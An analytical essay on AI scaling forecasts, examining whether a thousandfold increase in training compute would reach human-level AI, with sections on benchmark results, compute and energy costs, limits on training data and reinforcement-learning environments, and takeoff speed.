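Tim Dettmers, who works on hardware and software for large language models, thought human-level AI was physically impossible on ordinary computers. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, a chip can only shed so much heat from a given area, and clusters of chips lose efficiency as they grow. He expected about two more orders of magnitude from hardware and one or two more from networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. After that, he thought only quantum computers might help, in the mid-2030s. He set a demanding standard for human-level AI, which was that it make no silly mistakes. He largely agreed with Perez about AI that only had to solve problems better than people on average.

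Kokotajlo, at the other end, wrote that if five more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough for transformative AI, it would probably arrive within about five years, because developers could already afford most of that increase. If it took more than seven orders of magnitude, the world would have to wait for new ideas. He gave existing methods about a 30% chance of being enough. His forecast implied a 39% chance of AGI before 2030, compared with 5% for a participant who posted as SDM. SDM expected larger language models to understand language about as well as people do, but doubted that they would also learn long-term planning, which SDM considered a separate breakthrough that might take decades.

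### Probabilities for larger increases

The participants gave dates, which are only indirect evidence of how much compute they thought AI needed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gave explicit probabilities in a response to Kokotajlo's thought experiment about computers a trillion times faster. He considered AI systems built with 2020 techniques that can plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform people at important tasks.

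Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough if developers scaled up models that predict text, images and video. If that failed, he gave a 40% chance to training a brain-sized network on thousands of video games, which adds 26 percentage points. If that failed too, he gave 10% to everything else, which adds about 4. His total is 65%, compared with Kokotajlo's 80–90%. For 10²⁹ FLOP, about a million times the largest runs of 2020, Carlsmith gave 25%. He then subtracted 5 points for the engineering, data collection and fundraising that developers would have to finish by 2030.

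These numbers rise by 40 points over six orders of magnitude, so a thousandfold increase adds about 20 points on average. His 25% is also close to an answer to today's question, since 5 × 10²⁹ is only five times the amount he was considering. That figure should be raised because algorithms have improved since then, and lowered because the first thousandfold increase wasn't enough. Carlsmith also distrusted the method, because a trillion sounds impressive whether or not anyone understands how abilities grow with compute. He wanted to see what probabilities the same exercise would have produced in earlier decades, without hindsight.

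### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3 had about five years earlier, which is growth of a little over 4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and the trend pointed to around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

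Training compute didn't grow by Kokotajlo's five orders of magnitude within five years. If it grew 5x a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in early 2028. He had already written in 2021 that an increase of four or more orders of magnitude would take new chip factories as well as money, and he put his median at 2030.

Training runs may soon exceed Dettmers's limit of three or four orders of magnitude. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reports that the largest data center in December 2025 could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Three months of training there would use about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over four and a half orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used.

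The 1,600-fold figure probably understates how far developers have scaled up training by late 2026, because most leading companies no longer disclose their training compute and the largest known run may not be the largest. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but marks the estimate as speculative. For some older Claude models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. Those estimates can't be used as evidence of how scores depend on compute, because calculating them required assuming that relationship.

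### What systems can and cannot do after the first thousandfold

METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 9 seconds for GPT-3 and roughly half a day for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for Opus 4.6 falls to about an hour. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would need a success rate above 80%, which would make the horizon shorter still.

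The horizons also depend on METR's choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, and beyond that, difficulty rose steadily again. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024 may have come from models passing through the range where difficulty barely rises.

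*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a wider set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when a task needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

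By contrast, few tests of well-defined problems are still hard for the best systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored only about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. For that result, OpenAI ran the model with software that included some memory management OpenAI had designed. With the standard software that ARC Prize, the benchmark's creator, uses to compare models, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in six months. Astra also scored about 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

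Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that AGI was here. ARC Prize made no such claim for Astra, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed Brockman's. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If AGI means being able to learn unfamiliar games and solve hard mathematics, Astra arguably qualifies. If it means doing nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, tests that use real work are more relevant.

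The results there are much weaker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of AI abilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with human judges comparing the AI's work to a paid professional's. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark came out.

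Reliability is part of the difficulty. In a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, and an analyst with that record would need close supervision.

So on the definition used here, a thousand times GPT-3's scale has not been enough, even with six years of better algorithms. But the sceptics of 2020 were also wrong about a lot. Perez gave only a 50% chance to the step from seeing to acting, and Astra now completes 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of whether a model can operate a computer. SDM thought long-term planning might take decades, but it has at least partly arrived with models that work for hours on a software project.

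### How much of the progress came from scale

Not all of this came from the thousandfold increase. Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the stage that the scaling laws describe, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, learn this way to write long chains of thought before they answer. They also use much more compute each time they run.

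GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is the closest thing to a test of pre-training alone. It used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, or roughly 700 times GPT-3's total. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow compared its performance with the trend across Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta had released eight of these, of very different sizes, within eight months. Algorithms had little time to change, so the differences between the models mostly show the effect of compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as that trend predicted, or slightly better.

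GPT-4.5 was still a disappointment. Scaling had produced the modest improvement that was predicted, but smaller models had improved faster by other means. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Before reasoning models, developers spent about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new post-training techniques, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training performed equally well. This tenfold saving in pre-training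 is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

Gains like these can't continue at the same rate. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of the pre-training budget, it would match that budget after eight months, and further increases would then cost as much as any other large increase in training. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons were growing about 10x a year in early 2026, compared with 3x before 2024, and similarly forecasts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

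Compute at the time of use also contributes to a model's performance, and not letting the model write out its reasoning partly removes this contribution. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives Astra a 50% horizon of around 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. This suggests that the network itself has improved a lot, but not necessarily because it is larger. Latent Space describes Astra as "lightly looped", which usually means information passes through some of the network's layers more than once. Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need many steps in sequence.

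A few people have tried to measure directly how scale affects time horizons. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares METR's time horizons with Epoch's compute estimates and finds that models with ten times the training compute have horizons five times as long. The factor is 3.2 when only four GPT models are included. Both figures include the effect of better algorithms, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. For example, the Chinese model Qwen2 72B was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. The effect of compute alone is therefore probably smaller. Task length also correlated more closely with release date than with compute, as one would expect if much of the progress came from something other than compute.

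Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests the same thing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines why the company's progress sped up over the previous year. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's best guess is that progress doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR ruled out an increase in compute as the cause. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

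Scale still matters, because reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, and larger pre-trained models succeed more often. Most of the compute behind a model is also used outside the final training run. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments, which helped to find the better methods.

### What a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take

At 5x a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 4.3 years. Counting from Grok 4, that means late 2029. The date is sensitive to the growth rate:

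| Growth in the largest training run | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 6x a year | 3.9 |
| 5x a year | 4.3 |
| 4x a year | 5.0 |
| 2.6x a year | 7.2 |

The last row uses the past year's growth rate for total AI computing capacity, from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while if each takes a larger share of it. But if runs grow 5x a year and the stock 2.6x, the largest run's share must grow about 16-fold over those 4.3 years. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so growth in training runs would probably slow well before then unless chip production speeds up.

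Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 GWh of electricity. If both scale in proportion to compute, a single training run a thousand times larger would cost $490 billion, about half a percent of world output, and use 310 TWh, roughly what the United Kingdom uses in a year. Spread over a year, that would be an average of 35 GW.

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers usually get about 40% of that speed in training. At this rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy 40 million H100s for a year. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest in the world, has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. Finishing the run in a year would take 57 such sites, with a total capacity of about 63 GW and a construction cost of $2 trillion. The $2 trillion is more than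 the $490 billion above because the run would use up only part of the hardware's life. The Wisconsin site that Lee describes would need about nine years to finish the run by itself.

Better hardware will reduce these numbers. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra racks should each deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and about 25,000 of them could do the required training in a year at 40% utilisation. Each rack holds 576 processor dies, for a total of 14 million. The largest training systems have also grown, from about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 2022 to about 10²¹ in 2026, or roughly 12-fold every two years. Another 12-fold increase, which may come somewhat later than 2028, would give a system that could do about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, almost a third of the requirement.

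So physics doesn't rule out a thousandfold increase, at least over the next decade. Money seems to be the tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing 4x a year. If that growth continued, its compute budget would pass $490 billion in under two years, though a single run would get only part of it, and would reach the trillions within another two. No company can keep that up unless its revenue grows almost as fast. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) calculated that developers could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute for less than 1% of world output. A run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 25,000 times GPT-4's compute, so its cost would be close to the most that societies have been willing to spend on a new technology.

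This limit was already part of what forecasters disagreed about in 2023. In *AI Timelines*, Habryka asked three of them when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do remotely that year. The median forecasts were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra, and 40 for Ege Erdil, who was then at Epoch AI. Kokotajlo and Cotra both thought that developers could scale up quickly for a few years by buying chips that already existed or were easy to make, and that growth would then slow to the pace of chip manufacturing. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before that slowdown, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive after.

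### Whether the next thousandfold would be enough

The optimistic case depends on how much else would improve while compute grew a thousandfold. If ten times the compute makes the time horizon 3.2 to 5 times as long, a thousand times the compute makes it about 34 to 120 times as long. A 12-hour horizon would then grow to between two and a half and nine months of full-time work. If METR's 131-day doublings continued for 4.3 years instead, it would grow to about 24 years of work. The first calculation mostly reflects models from before large-scale reinforcement learning, and the second assumes that developers keep finding gains as large as those of recent years. With any horizon in that range, AI could probably do most research and office work that has a clear goal.

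The record of proposed barriers also supports this view. Patel's essay is a debate between a believer and a sceptic. In 2023, the sceptic could say that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning increases a language model's underlying abilities, and that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of a benchmark of real programming tasks. Neither is a good argument now. The believer also asks why there should be a hard ceiling just above what the latest models can do, when earlier predictions of such ceilings had failed. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

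The sceptical case is strongest for work that can't be checked automatically. Reinforcement learning has helped most with coding and mathematics, where a program can test the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take years to show. If progress on such tasks depends on a training signal that doesn't exist, more compute will mostly improve what models are already good at. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already visible in data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. In OpenAI's internal work, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results imply. Naam's evidence covers only a few months and leaves out Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, but real work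 is a better guide to human-level AI than benchmark tasks are.

Erdil had more general doubts. He gave a 50% chance that compute-based models like Davidson's captured most of what mattered. If they didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. He also thought AI might have a persistent weakness, such as difficulty applying what it learns in one field to another, that would stop it from fully automating research. Finding enough training data for a run this large is another obstacle.

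One sceptical calculation comes from *10x more training compute*, which extends its trend to tasks that take a person 100 years and estimates that they would require about 10³⁵ FLOP of training compute. The author treats the ability to do such tasks as a mark of weak superintelligence. The author's optimistic limit for any feasible run is 10³¹ FLOP, from 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 units running for a year. That figure makes sense only if each unit is a rack of 72 chips, which would mean 36 million chips. But the extrapolation is weak because it assumes that algorithms will contribute no more than they did in the past, and because a 100-year horizon is a much higher bar than doing a professional's job.

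The evidence so far suggests that a thousandfold increase in pre-training alone would not be enough, because GPT-4.5 gained so little from its last tenfold increase. A thousandfold increase combined with four or five years of better algorithms and reinforcement learning has a much better chance, probably more than 50% for work whose results can be checked. For work that depends on judgement, the freelance results are rising quickly from a low level, but it's too early to tell whether they will keep rising.

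Developers may also be unable to get better algorithms without larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the possibility that much algorithmic progress comes from methods that only become useful in larger training runs. In that case, a shortage of chips or money that stopped training runs from growing would also slow algorithmic progress. Davidson counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this, but he doesn't rule it out.

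## How the supply of training data limits a scale-up

A developer who wanted to train with a thousand times Grok 4's compute would need more text as well as more chips, about 32 times as much under the compute-optimal rule. At 20 tokens per parameter and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the amount of text for any run is:

training tokens ≈ √(20/6 × training compute)

Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute corresponds to about 41 trillion tokens of data, though xAI may have used a different number. A training run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP corresponds to about 1,300 trillion tokens.

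### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written, and have since updated their numbers. They start from Google's index, which they estimate holds about 250 billion web pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes per token, this is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

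Most of this text isn't good enough to train on. They assume that 10–40% is usable, and that training on it several times is equivalent to having 3 to 5 times as much. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same work, gives about 300 trillion, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The stock also grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text, while the compute used for pre-training quadruples each year.

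A compute-optimal run would use up 400 trillion tokens at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's compute. If the largest runs keep growing 5x a year, they will reach that size in mid-2028. Villalobos and colleagues also forecast a median year of 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal would reach the limit about a year earlier.

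| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens under the rule | Compared with 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's requirement, 2026 algorithms | 4 × 10²⁶ | 37 trillion | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 10% |
| 100 times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | about equal |
| 1,000 times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1,300 trillion | 3 times |
| Davidson's requirement, 2026 algorithms | 1.4 × 10³³ | 68,000 trillion | 170 times |

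The two requirements assume that algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020. There is plenty of text to meet Kokotajlo's requirement, but human text won't be nearly enough to meet Davidson's. The sceptic in Patel's 2023 debate thought that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP, and that developers had five orders of magnitude too little data. Measured against 400 trillion tokens, the shortfall is a little over three orders of magnitude.

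More compute would still help for a while after the text ran out. If both exponents in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted are 0.35, half of the avoidable loss in a compute-optimal run comes from having too few parameters and half from having too little data. A larger model trained on the same text can remove only the first half. Halving the avoidable loss normally takes about 50 times as much compute, so adding compute to a fixed stock of text can never reduce the loss by more than a 50-fold increase with unlimited text would. A run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP limited to 400 trillion tokens would do about as well as one with unlimited text and 60% of the compute.

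This calculation is optimistic, because the 400 trillion tokens already include repeated text, and larger models get less out of repetition.

### Repeating text

One pass through the training data is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured this more directly by comparing each run on repeated data with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300.

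Five epochs at half value make a text worth about three times its size, which is the bottom of the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Chai and Xiong also found that the extra loss from repetition grows almost in proportion to

(epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

Suppose developers have 100 trillion unique tokens and train on them four times. Increasing compute from 5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP then means making the model ten times larger, which makes the extra loss about twelve times larger. In the paper's experiments, more compute eventually made models worse, however it was divided between model size and epochs. But the main experiments used models with at most 361 million parameters, hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the larger model in this example.

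Better training methods can prevent much of this damage. The main problem is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero throughout training, makes memorising harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut its measure of overfitting by about 70%. It also found that a large model trained for a few epochs can outperform a small one trained for many. With 500 million unique tokens and the same compute, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs did clearly better than one with 700 million trained for ten.

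Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, helps further. Kim and colleagues combined it with stronger weight decay and estimated that, with unlimited compute, they could match the best result of the standard method with 5.17 times less data. Running an ensemble takes more compute than running one model, but they trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the improvement. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on 100 million tokens. Under an earlier recipe, loss stopped falling at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose. With ensembles and better-tuned settings, loss was still falling at 10²⁰ FLOP, about 30,000 times the compute-optimal amount for that much text.

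The fivefold gain assumes unlimited compute and comes from experiments that used about a millionth of the text a frontier developer has. If it held at full scale, it would more than cover the threefold shortage of text for a thousandfold scale-up.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write new training text. This risks model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually stop reproducing the rarer and more varied parts of human writing.

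Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. Models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch gave worse results. The speed-up may come partly from cleaner writing, because the comparison web text was unfiltered. Larger models also tolerated less synthetic text, which is discouraging for a scale-up.

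Returns diminish quickly when a model keeps rephrasing the same documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 32 new versions of each document in a 200-million-token dataset. The result was about 18 times as much synthetic text as real text, but it helped only as much as adding 48% more real text would have, and the gains had almost stopped. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised the benefit to the equivalent of 80% more real text, with less sign of a plateau. The model that generated the text had trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge that wasn't in the original documents.

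*SYNTH* is a set of about 80 billion synthetic tokens that researchers at PleIAs and several universities made mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that small models trained on SYNTH compete with similar models trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens. The SYNTH-trained models did much worse on tests of broad knowledge, and the reasoning in the synthetic text came partly from a frontier model.

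Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, and the company that prepared its training data generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Synthetic text that only rewrites what people have written therefore seems to increase the supply of training data by a modest factor. Synthetic text could add more in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, because a model can then discover things that weren't in its training text.

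### Other media and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens, and all video to 1,350 trillion. If all of this were as useful as web text, developers would have about four times as much raw data. That would support about 18 times as much compute, enough for a little under two years of growth at 5x a year. But these estimates come without ranges, and much of what a video contains may not help a model write software or plan a project.

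Private messages and closed social media platforms would add about 2,000 trillion tokens and postpone the limit by about a year and a half. However, training on this data would seriously violate privacy, and no single company has access to all of it.

Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues consider this uneconomical. The cost seems less unreasonable compared with that of a $490 billion training run, but people typing nonstop to fill a quota probably wouldn't write very good text.

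### Reinforcement-learning environments

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and environments instead of text. An environment is a setting in which a model can act and have its results scored, such as a software project with automatic tests or a copy of a shopping website. The supply of environments is harder to measure than the supply of text, because nobody has a count of environments like the count of web pages.

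He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to expand this kind of data: new environments, new tasks, and more attempts at the same tasks. They measured how much of the avoidable loss each one removed, where loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate. For an 8-billion-parameter model working on mathematics and code, their fitted exponents imply these reductions from a 32-fold increase:

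| What increases 32-fold | Reduction in avoidable loss |
|---|---|
| Environments | 76% |
| Tasks | 59% |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 32% |

With only a few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect. In other fields, most of the benefit of new environments came from very different settings, such as an unfamiliar app or software project, and less came from changing the tools within a familiar one. Training started to deteriorate at about 9 synthetic environments per real environment, 3 synthetic tasks per real task, and 1.4 synthetic attempts per real attempt. These exact ratios may not carry over to frontier models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary environments, so developers can't assume that a trend from one field will continue in another.

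Companies are spending heavily to increase the supply. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 firms that sell environments. An environment that copies a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

The compute to train on a task can cost much more than people expect. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task in each training run. If half of a $490 billion budget went to training on tasks like this, developers would need about 500 million of them. Longer tasks would reduce that number but are harder to build. Mechanize concludes that developers should spend much more on good tasks, because poor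 ones waste compute. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

AI systems can already help build environments. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a way to make existing tasks harder automatically, which cut Claude Opus 5's success rate on one benchmark from 86.67% to 28.57%. The paper also reports gains from training on the harder tasks. *EnvHarness* (2026) uses environments to collect reusable skills for models without retraining them. Environments tailored to the limit of a model's current ability outperformed the same number of unmodified ones by 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points. Both methods make existing environments more useful, but He and colleagues found the largest gains from entirely new settings.

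### How a shortage of data could slow takeoff

Takeoff could slow even if compute is plentiful, because some feedback takes a long time to collect. In comments on Redwood Research's blog, readers asked whether training AI to do month-long work would require environments that last a month, and suggested that developers want about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but each step has to wait for the results of the previous one. If every attempt took a month, 100 steps would take more than eight years.

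AI systems work faster than people, so a software project that takes a person a month might take an AI system a day. The same 100 steps would then take a little over three months. The delay remains for work that depends on the outside world, such as running a biology experiment, managing staff or finding out whether customers like a product, because more chips don't speed it up. Developers could train on shorter tasks instead, but they don't know whether the skills would carry over. Cotra faced the same uncertainty about horizon length.

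Davidson's model leaves out data and environments, so it can't represent this delay. AI could reach his 20% mark early by automating tasks that have plenty of text and automatic checks, and then take years to automate the rest because feedback on them is scarce. The period from 20% to 100% would then be longer than the effective FLOP gap suggests.

### How better learning could remove the limit

People learn from far less data than language models do. Someone who heard speech at 2.5 words a second for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words in 20 years, or 1.3 billion tokens. The 41 trillion tokens that the compute-optimal rule implies for Grok 4 are about 30,000 times that. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also learn from sight and touch and evolution gave the brain a head start, but it shows that general intelligence doesn't require trillions of words.

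Sample efficiency is the ability to learn a lot from little data. If a new method made models ten times more sample-efficient, the same text would be enough for a training run with about a hundred times as much compute. The method might also let models learn a profession from a few dozen projects, as people do, in which case the wait for feedback would matter much less.

Such a gain could make takeoff abrupt. While data limited training, developers would probably keep building data centres to serve customers and run experiments. If total AI computing capacity kept growing 2.6x a year, they would have about seven times as much after two years, and could move much of it to training as soon as the new method worked. With this stock of available compute, called a compute overhang, progress that would otherwise have taken two years might happen within one training run.

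The sceptic in Patel's debate thought such a gain unlikely, because it would have to be larger than the improvement from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers that language models use now. That improvement took more than 20 years. The gains so far from weight decay and ensembling have also come in moderate steps, which developers could adopt gradually. Suddenly removing the limit would probably require a different kind of learning algorithm, perhaps one closer to the brain's.

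### What evidence would distinguish the two

The most direct evidence would come from testing the new methods on trillions of tokens. If the fivefold gain shrinks at that scale, a shortage of text will start to slow pre-training around 2028, but if it holds, developers can postpone the limit by a few years. To postpone it further while compute grows 5x a year, they would have to improve sample efficiency about 2.2x (the square root of 5) every year.

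To measure the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning, researchers could give a model and a professional the same unfamiliar job and count how many attempts each needs to become competent. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write* describes current reinforcement learning as much less sample-efficient than a human researcher. If the gap stays large while benchmark scores rise, AI will probably keep improving fastest on tasks it can easily attempt many times, and takeoff will be slower. If the gap closed quickly, that would be a warning of an abrupt takeoff, especially if models also learned to do month-long work by training on short tasks.

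If developers spend a growing share of their budgets on environments and expert feedback while chips become easier to get, that would also be evidence that data is becoming the tighter limit.

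## How the training requirement sets the speed of takeoff

Davidson calculates the length of takeoff by dividing the effective FLOP gap by how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute human-level AI needs than AI at his 20% mark.

The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simple example in which the weaker AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms and human-level AI takes 10³⁶, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending on training grows 30% a year, FLOP per dollar 40%, and the efficiency of algorithms 40%, all compounding continuously. Effective compute is the product of the three, so its growth rate is their sum, 110%. At that rate, effective compute triples each year, growing by about half an order of magnitude, and crossing the gap takes almost 13 years.

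### How large the gap is

The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured AI's abilities as water rising over a landscape where higher ground represents tasks that are harder for machines. If the area of each region represents the economic value of its tasks, the effective FLOP gap is how much further the water has to rise, after covering 20% of the land, to cover the highest peak. Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, and he considers one to eight plausible.

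The gap can't be larger than the distance between existing AI and human-level AI. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so with a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap could be at most 11.5 orders of magnitude. He also judged that a model trained with 300 times as much compute, about 10²⁷ FLOP, still wouldn't be able to readily perform 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

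The *Takeoff speeds report* also roughly estimates where the 20% mark lies. The value that AI added to the economy seemed to double every two years, while the largest training run grew about tenfold in the same time. If the AI of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year, equivalent to about 1% of cognitive work, reaching 20% would take more than four further doublings and at least 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That would lower the limit to about 7.5.

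Comparing models suggests that AI able to do all tasks would take about five orders of magnitude more training compute than AI able to do 20% of them. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. After trying both models, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of 300 × 300, or 90,000 times. This guess is little more than an impression. Benchmarks give a somewhat firmer comparison, since language models should master some with about 10,000 times less compute than others if existing trends continue. Jobs differ more than benchmarks do, so the gap for the whole economy is probably larger than 10,000 times.

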